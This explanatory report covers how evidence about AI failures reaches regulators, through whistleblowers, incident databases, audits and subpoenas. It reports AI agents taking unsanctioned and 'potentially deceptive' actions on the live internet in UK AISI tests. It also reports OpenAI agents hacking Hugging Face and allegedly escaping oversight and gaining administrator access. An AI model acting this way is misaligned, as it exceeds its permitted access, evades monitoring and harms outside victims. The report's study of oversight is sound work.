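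Six senators from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate on 15 May 2025. According to Legisletter's summary, the bill would protect workers who warn Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss. Workers who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back and double the pay they had lost. The bill covers "AI security vulnerabilities" as well as violations, so workers would not always have to show that the company had broken a law.

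The Senate sent the bill to its health, education and labour committee on the day it was introduced. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups later wrote to the committee's chairman in support. The bill was still in committee in July 2026, and PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* listed no hearing or amendment.

| | SB 53 | EU channel | Federal bill |
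|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Employees who work on critical safety risks | Anyone with a professional link to the provider | People who develop or deploy AI |
| What they can report | Catastrophic danger, or a breach of SB 53 | Breaches of the AI Act and other harmful practices | Security vulnerabilities and violations |
| Who receives it | The company, the attorney general or a federal authority | The AI Office | The employer, the Justice Department or Congress |
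| Status | In force | Open, with legal protection since August 2026 | In committee in July 2026 |

### What employees know about the channels

Some employees do not know about the channels they could use to report concerns. In 2025 AIWI surveyed people who worked at frontier developers, and Koch described the results in his interview. Among respondents whose companies claimed to have a whistleblowing policy, 55% did not know that it existed. More than 90% could not name an organisation that supports whistleblowers. Roughly half had little confidence that they could judge whether something was a serious risk. Every respondent doubted that the government would understand a concern or act on it.

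Koch did not give the number of respondents, which matters most for the last result. If *n* randomly chosen people all give the same answer, up to about 3/*n* of the whole group could still answer differently, with 95% confidence. That is 10% for 30 respondents and 1% for 300. AIWI's respondents were also not a random sample. The organisation recruited them through its own network and an open call, both of which probably attracted people who already worried about the subject. The survey also came before SB 53 took effect and the EU channel opened.

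The results are still credible evidence that employees know little about whistleblowing, because people who answer a survey on the subject should know more about it than their colleagues. The distrust of government is harder to interpret, since distrustful people may be more likely to contact AIWI. A newer AIWI survey, designed with Coventry University, includes questions about small details that only an employee would know, to screen out impostors.

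### Two newspaper stories

Transformer's writer, who covered Edward Snowden's leaks for the Guardian, says that almost all the whistleblowers he has dealt with had tried an official channel before going to the press. AIWI's collection of cases includes 16 in which AI company insiders spoke anonymously through the press between March 2025 and February 2026. Six concerned OpenAI and five xAI. AIWI chose its cases from more than 70 and did not ask the companies to confirm them, so the counts are weak evidence of which company behaves worst.

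On 14 August 2025 Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules for its chatbots, a document of about 200 pages, allowed romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. The day after the report, Senator Josh Hawley announced an inquiry and demanded records from the company. Later that month 44 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies.

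No incident law would have revealed this information, because a sentence in a rulebook is not an event and so could not have been a serious incident or a critical safety incident, however many children it affected. An internal complaint might also have failed. As AIWI notes, Meta's lawyers, engineers and chief ethicist had all approved the document, and a complaint would probably have gone to some of the same people. Reuters could decide that the rules mattered without relying on a legal definition. A senator could also understand them without technical help, which partly explains why the story reached the Senate in a day, while news of the Medicare breach took 92 days to reach a prime minister.

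The other story, about Gemini's break-ins at three companies, concerned a technical failure. The test took place in May 2026, and Google confirmed the break-ins about four months later, in September, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about them. Fischer and Presta give a figure of almost two months, presumably because they count from a later date, perhaps when Google learned of the break-ins.

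In the forwarding rule, a reporter's call raises *q*, the chance of discovery, to nearly 100%. If the company then stays silent, it only lets somebody else give the first account. But reporters call only after a source has talked, and a reporter who cannot see the logs depends on that source and the company for the technical facts. There may also be break-ins that no source has mentioned.

Companies also try to identify journalists' sources, so employees who speak to reporters anonymously may not stay anonymous. AIWI cites a February 2026 report that OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT with access to staff emails and Slack messages. According to the report, the team used it to compare news articles with internal documents and work out which employees could have leaked them.

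### Victims and users

Victims know about the harm but often don't know its cause. Services Australia did not know that an agent had been in its files. Hugging Face detected the July attack and disclosed it itself, but it is a large technology company with engineers who can read its logs. A person whose job application was rejected by a faulty algorithm may never suspect that the algorithm was at fault.

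Europeans who suspect a problem with an AI system can complain to the AI Office through the European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool*. They must give their names, the country where the event happened and a detailed description. The office sends a reference number and can pass the complaint to a national authority if the complainant agrees. The tool covers only systems that the AI Office alone supervises and excludes complaints about Articles 53 to 55, which set out the duties of general-purpose model providers.

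One of those duties is to report serious incidents, so a member of the public cannot use the form to complain that a frontier developer hid one. A company that has built a product on the developer's model can complain through a separate channel, which CADE's *European Commission introduces new channels for reporting AI Act violations* describes. That company can probably spot technical faults better than an ordinary user, but it depends on the developer for its product and may hesitate to complain, especially since the channel does not accept anonymous complaints, according to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models*.

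In the United States, users can complain to the Federal Trade Commission or a state attorney general. The commission uses complaints to look for patterns and does not resolve individual ones, so a single complaint about a chatbot may have no effect until the commission receives many similar ones.

A lawsuit can reveal much more. The plaintiff first files a complaint, which is usually public and can quote the chatbot conversations that the user or the family still has. If the judge lets the case go ahead, *discovery* begins, when each side can demand the other's documents and question its witnesses. In British Columbia's suit over the school shooting, discovery could show what OpenAI's staff saw in the shooter's account and what they said about it. Bereaved parents have taken similar material to both Congress and the courts.

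Lawsuits are slow and expensive, and a plaintiff has to show that the AI system caused the harm. Judges can also order the parties to keep documents confidential, and most companies would rather settle than let a trial expose their internal messages. Koch describes a former Google employee who sued after raising concerns about research misconduct and losing their job. Google failed to get the case thrown out, and the two sides settled. If a settlement is confidential, a regulator learns little beyond the original complaint.

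### Outside researchers

Independent researchers can repeat their tests and publish their methods, which makes their evidence easier to verify than a leak. However, they can test only models that developers have released, and they usually cannot tell how often a flaw has harmed real users.

It can also be hard to decide whom to tell about a vulnerability. Bommasani and colleagues point out that models from different developers may share the same one. A researcher who tells only the company whose model she tested may leave its competitors' users exposed, but publishing immediately would help attackers.

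Some people with close access to AI models have little legal protection if they report concerns. Nathan Labenz, who hosts the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release in 2023. He thought that the testing programme was too small and the safety measures ineffective, and he took his concerns to the company's board. By his account, OpenAI then dropped him from the programme. SB 53 would not protect a tester like him today, because he was not an employee. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge the case for covering such people, but warn that developers might then need extra reporting channels and legal arrangements.

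### How a case enters a public database

Public databases collect what all these people have made known. The four best-known ones work differently:

- *The AI Incident Database* encourages public submissions with a leaderboard of contributors. In October 2025 it held about 1,200 incidents, drawn from 5,300 reports.
- *The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor* scans news media that it considers reputable.
- *The AIAAIC Repository*, whose initials stand for AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies, also accepts public submissions. By its definition an incident has to have become public, as Sidhu and colleagues note.
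- *The MIT AI Incident Tracker* sorts cases from the AI Incident Database by cause and type of harm, using a language model. It is a new arrangement of old cases, so its total should not be added to the others.

All four depend largely on what journalists choose to cover. Journalists will report a death on a public road but may not report a hundred wrongly refused benefit claims. Events are also less likely to be included if they happen in countries with few reporters or are reported in languages that contributors do not read. Confidential reports from companies to regulators appear only if somebody publishes them.

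### Counting incidents like cases of a disease

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how far press coverage distorts the record. It used self-driving cars because California requires companies testing them to report every collision to its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within ten days, and the miles driven each year. This gives an official count to compare with the AI Incident Database.

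The monthly incident counts from the database and the DMV barely move together. Between January 2019 and February 2025, the database recorded at most four incidents a month, while the DMV recorded up to 22. The correlation was 0.123, so one series explains about 1.5% of the variation in the other. Shifting the database counts by up to six months to allow for late reporting did little to improve the match.

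The researchers then sorted each month into one of six phases, modelled on the stages of an epidemic: no known cases, rare, rapidly expanding, endemic and unmitigated, endemic but mitigated, and rare thanks to mitigation. The database and the DMV figures gave the same phase in 15.3% of months. Chance alone would have produced 9.7%. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement beyond chance, is therefore

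(0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

where 1 would be full agreement and 0 no better than chance.

Some of the mismatch is expected, because the DMV counts minor bumps that no newspaper would report and the database includes crashes outside California. A record of newsworthy accidents can be accurate without tracking the number of collisions. But anyone who uses the database's monthly total to measure how dangerous the cars are will be badly misled. Sean McGregor, who co-wrote the study, started the database, which makes the study's criticism of it more credible.

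Even a complete count of incidents must be divided by a measure of use, such as miles driven, to give a rate. If self-driving cars had 20 collisions in 2 million miles one year and 30 in 6 million miles the next, the count would rise by half while the rate fell from ten to five per million miles. In the California data, Abraham and colleagues found that the count stayed flat while the rate fell, and concluded that growth in driving explained the number of incidents. The fall in the rate was not statistically significant (p = 0.274), so the rate may not have changed.

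The researchers propose that experts decide the phase, using the statistics as one input. To demonstrate this, they read the database's reports and picked out Waymo's first incident in California, Cruise's arrival and Cruise's withdrawal as turning points. Two of these matched important changes in the official record. The researchers also had that record, so the exercise shows how a panel might work but does not test whether one would get the answer right without it.

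There is no official count of deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video of people), so the researchers estimated the spread of the tools used to make them from the popularity of eight software projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. After adjusting the number of incidents for this spread and for media attention, they dated a lasting rise in risk to March 2022, about a year before the raw number surged. Under their six-phase rule, the problem counted as "endemic and mitigated", but they overrode the rule and chose "unmitigated" because no outside measure had been shown to reduce the risk overall. That may well be the better label, but the override shows how much the classification depends on the experts' judgement.

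It is hard to find a clear example of a regulator opening a case, or a legislature changing a bill, because of an entry in one of these databases. The databases seem to influence regulators and legislatures mostly through the press. Abraham and colleagues describe a blog post from the AI Incident Database that called deepfake fraud "a default business model". Four days later the Guardian ran a story that described the post as a study. A legislator who read both might have taken them for two separate sources, although the database had built its record largely from news stories.

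California officials can use the DMV's figures for self-driving cars, so they have little need for a count based on press reports. Officials who deal with chatbots or deepfakes have no such figures. They can use the databases to find examples of a harm and the people it affected, but not to tell whether the harm is becoming more common per user.

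## How audit and evaluation findings reach the authorities

Unlike most outside researchers, an auditor can read a developer's records and question its staff, but usually under a contract that the developer wrote and pays for. That contract and any law behind it largely determine how much of what the auditor finds reaches an authority.

### Seven choices between a finding and a regulator

A good test case is Karl Koch's claim that one developer's monitoring was down for three to four weeks. An outage like that harms nobody directly, so it fits none of the legal definitions of an incident, but an auditor could discover one.

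Whether an auditor finds an outage in a developer's monitoring depends first on who commissions the audit and who sets its scope. The same company often does both. The auditor may have to check whether the developer has a monitoring policy, whether the policy is good, or whether the monitors ran every day of the year. Only the last check would reveal the outage. She also needs access to the logs. If she can only read the policy and interview the head of security, she has to take the developer's word that the monitors were running.

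The developer normally sees the auditor's draft report. This is reasonable, since the developer can correct mistakes and point out details that may help an attacker. But it can also argue that a problem such as an outage was immaterial, and outsiders will not see the auditor's original wording. The full report then goes to the developer's managers, its board or a public authority, depending on the contract or the law. The public usually gets a shorter, partly redacted version.

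The last choice is whether the auditor may, or must, report findings directly to the authority. If the auditor's contract forbids it, the developer can keep a finding it dislikes inside the company, unless a law requires the auditor to report with or without the developer's consent.

### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois SB 315 is the first American law to require independent audits of frontier developers. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). Each must hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later.

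The developer chooses and pays the auditor. According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, the payment cannot depend on the result, and neither may have any other financial interest in the other. The auditor must get all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. However, the developer can require the auditor to keep these materials confidential, read them on its premises and take no notes.

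An official text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, from before its final enactment, limits the audit to the section on safety frameworks and related publications. The duty to report critical safety incidents is in a different section, so the auditor does not have to check whether the developer reported every incident it should have. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the scope more broadly, as compliance with the Act's obligations, while WSGR Data Advisor describes it as limited to the framework requirements.

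The auditor must describe "material" deviations from the developer's framework and the developer's reasons for them, and the lead auditor must sign the report. Because the law lets each developer write its own framework, the monitoring outage would be a deviation if the developer had promised continuous monitoring, but the auditor might have nothing to report if it had promised only "appropriate" monitoring.

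Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The pre-enactment text also requires it to send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, which summarises the enacted law, mentions only a copy on request. It is also unclear whether officials can get the redacted parts. The pre-enactment text allows redactions even in copies that officials request, but it also exempts unredacted reports in the state's possession from freedom of information requests, so its drafters evidently expected the state to hold some.

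The 30 days start only when the auditor delivers the report, and the text sets no deadline for delivery. If monitoring failed in January 2028 and the auditor delivered the report for 2028 in February 2029, the public might not read about the failure until March 2029. The text gives the auditor no duty or explicit right to warn the state sooner, and its whistleblower section protects the developer's employees but not the auditor's.

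### California's rules for auditors

California's governor signed two laws about AI auditors in September 2026, but neither requires developers to undergo an audit. One of them, AB 1405, requires anyone who audits an AI system's compliance with state law to register with the Government Operations Agency from 2029 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). The auditor gives the report to the audited company, and the law does not require anyone to send it to the agency or publish it.

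AB 1405 has stronger requirements for the content of the report. The auditor must list anything within the scope that she did not assess and any material gaps in her evidence or access. If the developer refused to show her the logs, she would have to record that in the report, whereas a reader of an ordinary report might assume that somebody had checked them. She must also keep the documents supporting her results for at least ten years.

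SB 813 creates a voluntary scheme under which the state can designate *independent verification organisations*, auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. By 2028 a state agency must work out how to choose and suspend them. The auditors must report directly to the Legislature every year. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the report covers the organisation's methods and any changes to its governance, funding or application. It need not include any findings about AI systems, so legislators might not learn from it that a model had failed a test.

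### Brussels, Washington and the boardroom

Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice agree to have qualified outside evaluators test their most capable models, unless a model is about as safe as one already assessed or the developer has searched for an evaluator and found none. The developer must give the AI Office a report on the model by the time it goes on sale in the EU, and include any available reports from the outside evaluators. If the developer sends an interim version, the full report can follow up to 15 business days later.

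Under the Code, when researchers test a model after its release, the developer should also generally not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. This limit gives the developer time to fix a flaw without letting it suppress the result. But evaluators' confidentiality agreements still limit what goes into the report to the AI Office, and companies that haven't signed the Code have made none of these commitments.

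In the United States, the government does some of the testing. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI later agreed to submit new models before release. A 2026 presidential order added a voluntary scheme for such tests and ruled out compulsory approval.

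CAISI therefore learns of a dangerous result as soon as its staff find it, and no company can edit the draft before the government sees it. When the government announced the 2024 agreements, it said the companies would get feedback on safety improvements, but it gave no deadline for telling a regulator or Congress about dangerous results. CAISI also cannot stop a release itself.

The White House Accord of September 2026 has four layers, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring: controls on the models, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor and an independent committee of the company's board. The auditor reports to that committee, not to any public authority, and has no deadline.

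Under the accord, each company's verifier reports to the company. Board members can order managers to restore a broken monitoring system, and an auditor may speak more freely to them than in a document that rivals and plaintiffs can read. But a board committee also answers to the company's owners, who may lose money if a finding becomes public. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that three state legislators, who wrote the California, New York and Illinois laws, had called on 4 September for a pact that third parties would verify.

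ASPI's *Trump backs AI self-policing as Australia moves to mandate incident reports* (2026) mentions a ten-person oversight committee that was under consideration. The committee might have allowed someone outside the companies to read the findings. The accord was still voluntary in early December, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

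| Arrangement | Who does the examination | Who gets the findings | Within what time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Auditor hired by the developer | The developer, then the public and the state in redacted form | 30 days after the developer receives the report |
| California AB 1405 | Registered auditor | The company under audit | No deadline |
| California SB 813 | Designated organisation, if a company wants one | No required recipient; the agency and Legislature hear about methods and funding | Yearly, for methods and funding only |
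| EU Code of Practice | Outside evaluator appointed by the developer | The AI Office | By release in the EU, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report |
| CAISI agreements | The government | CAISI and the developer | At once for CAISI; no published deadline for anyone else |
| White House Accord | Auditor hired by the company | A committee of the company's board | No deadline |

### 122 runs at the UK AI Security Institute

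Government testers can also move faster than auditors under contract. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute ran seven models 122 times on simulated computer networks to measure their hacking skills. It deliberately left internet access on and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In ten of the runs, the models took the 19 unsanctioned actions mentioned earlier, all on the live internet.

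The actions took place between 25 and 28 July. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says a security alert went off on the morning of the 28th and staff stopped every run within an hour. The most serious attempts failed, and the institute found no real-world harm. It published the report on 4 August, a week after the alert, whereas OpenAI took much longer to report the Medicare breach.

The detail in the institute's report matters because the overall figure of ten runs in 122, or 8%, combines models with very different results. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 actions in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs, or 3%. The remaining five models took none in 44 runs. These percentages come from one test and would probably differ in another, partly because some agents used what an earlier one had left behind. The institute had also misconfigured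 some tasks so that they seemed impossible to solve as intended, though agents misbehaved in some runs without that problem.

The minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, described the models' behaviour less cautiously than the institute had. On 5 August he told The Indian Express that two models had taken "deliberate, deceptive actions". The institute had written that the behaviour was "potentially deceptive", and that it could not yet be certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world.

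Parliament received a formal account on 7 September, 41 days after the alert, although the summer recess probably explains much of the wait. The written statement, *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), covered the institute's case together with those at OpenAI and Anthropic, but left out the number of runs, the number of actions and the names of the models. A member who read only the statement would not know that one model accounted for almost all of the actions. Narayan reported that the government had committed £115 million to two programmes, one of which would build a capability to respond to incidents involving AI agents. Narayan also promised to consider stronger technical standards and cited security advice that the National Cyber Security Centre had published in August.

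The statement mentions no action by a regulator, and neither the centre nor the institute has enforcement powers. Three days earlier, Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, had asked Narayan which reporting rules applied to such incidents and whether they were adequate. Her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), is about the attack on Hugging Face and does not mention the institute's own tests, although they had been public for a month.

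In October the UK government said it would examine how organisations could identify and report near misses, according to Eastern Eye's *Kanishka Narayan calls for stronger UK cyber defences against AI threats*. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, objected that the announcement created no new regulatory powers, set no timetable and placed no obligations on developers. She added that a reporting duty might fall only on operators of essential services, who would be the victims.

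The finding became public after seven days. More than two months later, it had led to money, advice and plans to consider new rules. The delay came after publication, and faster reporting by the institute would have changed little because no British authority had the power to require much of the developers.

The institute's speed also depended on unusual circumstances. It was examining its own mistake, on its own computers, and no client could object to the draft. Its access to unreleased models rests on voluntary agreements, according to Country News' *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches*. Lord Tarassenko has proposed amendments in the House of Lords on statutory powers for the institute, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. The institute also planned an outside review by METR, the evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face attack. It was still working out the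 review's scope with METR when it published, so it may help decide what METR examines.

### Hiring tools in New York City

Under New York City's Local Law 144, audit findings reach the city almost entirely through publication. The law, enforced since July 2023, requires employers who use certain automated tools to screen candidates to have an independent auditor test the tools for bias every year. Employers must post a summary of the results online and tell applicants that they use the tool, but they do not have to send the audit to the city.

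The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If the tool selects 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the women's *impact ratio* is 30% ÷ 40%, or 0.75. American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. But the law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool.

The best-known compliance study is *Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright, Muenster and colleagues. Its 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found that 18 (4.6%) had posted audit reports and 13 had posted the notice for applicants. The 373 without audit reports did not necessarily break the law, because the rule covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. An employer with no audit on its website may use no such tool, think its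 tool is exempt, or be ignoring the law. The researchers called this "null compliance" because an outsider cannot tell which is true.

Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may be that fair. Alternatively, employers with bad results may have decided that their tools were not covered, or risked a fine (at most $500 for a first violation) rather than publish evidence for a discrimination suit.

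The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints to find violations, but it had received only two about these tools, according to an audit the New York State Comptroller published in December 2025. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 helpline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. When the department itself checked 32 companies, it found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

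Under this complaint system, an applicant who never saw a notice had little reason to suspect a tool, let alone complain about it, and one who did complain would probably have reached the wrong office. Two complaints are therefore almost no evidence of how common biased tools are. If employers had to file every audit with the department, or a signed statement that they use no covered tool, officials could at least separate the 373 silent employers into those that use a covered tool and those that say they don't.

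### When the developer pays

Apart from the government's own tests, most of these arrangements let the company choose or pay its examiner, who may soften the findings in order to be hired again. This risk is greater in frontier AI because only a few developers are large enough to need such audits, so an auditor that loses one of them as a client could lose much of its business.

The law can make it expensive for auditors to soften their reports, but as with fines for failing to report, the threat works only if somebody is likely to find out. As a hypothetical example, suppose an auditing firm earns $1 million a year in profit from a developer and expects to keep the work for five years. If a harsh report has a 40% chance of ending the relationship, it costs the firm $2 million on average. If discovery of a softened report would cost the firm its registration, and with it $10 million in profit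 from all its clients, softening pays as long as the chance of discovery is below 20%.

Under AB 1405 the agency can investigate after it receives a complaint. A developer is unlikely to complain that its report was too favourable, and outsiders cannot see the evidence. That leaves the auditor's own staff, whom the law protects if they tell the attorney general or the labour commissioner that their employer broke its rules. The law forbids auditors to seek or accept a job with a client during an audit, but an earlier version of the bill would also have barred them from taking one for 12 months afterwards. The chance that an overly favourable report is discovered is probably well under 20% unless the agency also re-examines a sample of audits on its own initiative, for which the ten years of stored documents would be very useful.

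Liability puts limited pressure on auditors. The Illinois fines, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, fall on the developer. The pre-enactment text gives injured people no right to sue under the Act. A developer could sue its auditor for careless work, but would seldom do so over a favourable report. SB 813 gives developers a better reason to want a credible audit, because a court hearing a claim for harm can treat an audit as relevant but not conclusive evidence.

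The strongest evidence that it matters how auditors are paid comes from pollution audits. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the existing system, plants chose and paid their own auditors, who routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and checked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants then polluted less.

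The experiment changed several things at once, so it is unclear how much random assignment would have achieved without the checks. Smoke is also easier to remeasure than an AI model's behavior, and Gujarat had many auditors to choose from. Still, a central fund and random assignment would be simple to add to a law like SB 315. They would work less well if only two or three firms had the expertise, because developers would soon know all of them.

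A direct reporting duty addresses a different problem, in which an auditor reports a finding honestly but the client withholds it. American securities law offers a model. If an auditor finds a serious illegal act at a listed company and the board fails to deal with it, the auditor must formally report this to the board, which then has one business day to inform the Securities and Exchange Commission. If the board does not, the auditor must send the commission the report, whether or not she resigns.

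An AI version could cover serious safety failures that the developer had not fixed within a set time. Giving the developer the first chance to act would also keep many minor findings from reaching the regulator. In the monitoring outage, a developer that repaired its monitors promptly would have nothing further to report. If it left them off, it would have a few days to explain itself to the regulator before the auditor reported the failure. Developers might respond by showing auditors less, but the Illinois access rule and California's requirement to list gaps would make that riskier.

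None of these remedies widens the question the auditor has to answer, so even an entirely independent auditor in Illinois may correctly report that a developer followed a weak framework. Public examiners also have conflicts of interest. In her letter, Onwurah also asked how Matt Clifford could remain chair of ARIA, a British public research funder, while taking a lobbying role at Anthropic. The UK institute needs the goodwill of the companies whose models it tests, though it has still published which models misbehaved.

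## How authorities obtain information nobody sent them

Whoever sends an authority an incident report or audit summary usually has some choice about what to include. An authority that wants to know more has to ask, use a legal power to demand an answer, or run its own test.

### From a phone call to a courtroom

These are the main tools. Those that depend on a company's response are listed roughly by how strongly they compel one. Details vary between countries, and the entries on subpoenas and lawsuits describe American practice.

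| Tool | Who may use it | What a company can refuse | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal question | Any official or legislator | Everything | Usually nothing |
| Legislator's letter | Any member of a legislature | Everything | Usually the letter, sometimes the reply |
| Formal request under a statute | An agency with that power, such as the European Commission | Confidential legal advice; it can also contest the scope | Little at first, perhaps a summary later |
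| Subpoena | An attorney general, an agency or a legislative committee | Confidential legal advice, and whatever a judge finds too broad | Usually nothing, unless the dispute reaches a court |
| Investigation | A regulator or prosecutor | Voluntary interviews; otherwise as for a subpoena | Its existence, if the authority announces it |
| Lawsuit | An authority with a legal claim | Confidential legal advice; a judge settles disputes | The complaint and most court filings |
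| The authority's own test | Anyone, for a product on sale | Access to unreleased models, unless a law requires it | Whatever the authority publishes |

An authority often opens an investigation and then serves subpoenas as part of it. If a company ignores an attorney general's subpoena, the attorney general has to ask a judge to enforce it. That can take months, so the two sides' lawyers commonly agree on a shorter list of documents, which the company delivers in batches.

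A letter asking for information can work well if the official has some other power over the company. In September 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware, Rob Bonta and Kathleen Jennings, wrote to OpenAI about several deaths linked to ChatGPT and asked for more information about its safety precautions. They were also reviewing OpenAI's plan to become a for-profit company and could have complicated or even stopped it (The San Francisco Standard, *California puts OpenAI on notice about ‘serious concerns’ with ChatGPT’s safety*, 2025). Senior members of OpenAI's legal team met them that week, and the chair of its board promised to address their concerns.

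An official loses some of that leverage after approving what the company wanted. Bonta cleared the restructuring later in 2025, but in return he got a binding agreement with security commitments, including an internal committee that reviews each model's safety, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a POLITICO report.

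Legislators acting alone have less leverage. Senator Josh Hawley demanded records from Meta in 2025 and later opened an investigation of OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, but a single senator cannot force a company to answer. A committee can issue a subpoena, but subpoenas have little effect on people in another country, so Altman could decline to appear before the Australian committee without much legal risk.

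### The Hugging Face attack

From 11 to 13 July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test of their hacking skills. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July, before anyone knew whose agents were responsible. OpenAI traced the attack to its own models on 20 July and told the public the next day.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after the attack began |
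|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | 5 |
| 20 July | OpenAI identifies its own agents as the attackers | 9 |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public | 10 |
| By 4 August | Fifteen state attorneys general tell OpenAI to keep its records | 24 at most |
| 26 August | OpenAI, METR and Redwood publish reports | 46 |
| Early September | California announces a formal investigation | 52–57 |
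| Later in September | California serves a subpoena | 81 at most |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI | 128 |

In a 21 July blog post quoted by Common Dreams, OpenAI named one of the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and described the other as a more capable, unreleased model. For the test, OpenAI had made both models less likely to refuse hacking tasks. It called its findings preliminary and said it was sharing them so that defenders could understand what had happened.

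OpenAI went public a day after it identified its agents, but took at least 29 days to tell Services Australia about the Medicare breach. The most likely reason is that Hugging Face had already published. Its engineers had their own records of the attack and good reason to keep looking for the culprit, so the chance of discovery (*q* in the forwarding rule) was high, while for the Medicare breach it was close to zero. OpenAI may also have thought the larger attack was more urgent.

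Common Dreams also reports a dispute over how to describe the event. Much of the press wrote that the models had "gone rogue", but Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected that OpenAI had given them both the task they pursued and the access they had. Her point affects what an authority asks for. An official who thinks a company ran a badly isolated test, as Bonta later did, will ask about the test's design, the staffing and earlier warnings, while one who thinks a machine rebelled will ask about the model.

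The attorneys general at first had to work from public accounts. MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reports that 15 of them, led by Iowa's Brenna Bird, wrote to Altman in early August directing OpenAI to preserve everything relating to the intrusion, including any use of other accounts or services. Such a letter produces no information itself, but a company that receives one can hardly claim later that it deleted logs routinely, and a court can penalise it for deleting them.

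One of the 15 offices got a basic fact wrong, or at least described it loosely. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (2026) states that OpenAI had "released" an experimental model in July, but OpenAI had described an internal test of a model that was not yet on sale. This matters legally because some laws apply only to products that a company has put on the market.

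On 26 August OpenAI published a detailed technical report. The evaluator METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, published reports the same day. Anyone could read these reports, including officials who had no power to demand them.

OpenAI also reported the attack to the EU's AI Office, which found the disclosure insufficient. In California, officials thought the attack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, so the law probably did not require OpenAI to report it to the state's emergency office. If OpenAI filed a report anyway, outsiders could not get it through a public records request, because SB 53 exempts such reports.

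### California's subpoena and lawsuit

Bonta said in September that his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks. If so, his office spent up to two months using milder methods before opening the formal investigation. The subpoena came later in September, as part of a wider inquiry into security incidents at OpenAI. Bonta said that month his office was also examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*.

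On 16 November he sued in San Francisco Superior Court. The 31-page complaint accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and of violating the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unfair or fraudulent business practices. No court has tested the allegations. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) and TheWrap, the state alleges that:

- OpenAI told the public that its experimental tests ran under strict controls and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped.
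- In incidents other than the Hugging Face attack, agents gained unauthorised access to software databases, websites and government databases that store sensitive health information.
- Some agents compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems.
- OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing.

The allegation about health databases does not necessarily mean that the agent read the patient records stored in them. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent read any in the Medicare case.

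The figure of 80 is best treated as a minimum, since Bonta spoke of "80 known incidents", his office of "at least 80", and TheWrap of "more than 80". It comes from OpenAI, which has the logs and presumably decided what to count as a loss of control. The state says that OpenAI has not answered detailed questions about these incidents. Without knowing the dates, victims and consequences, Bonta's office cannot tell whether there were 80 break-ins or a few break-ins and many harmless escapes.

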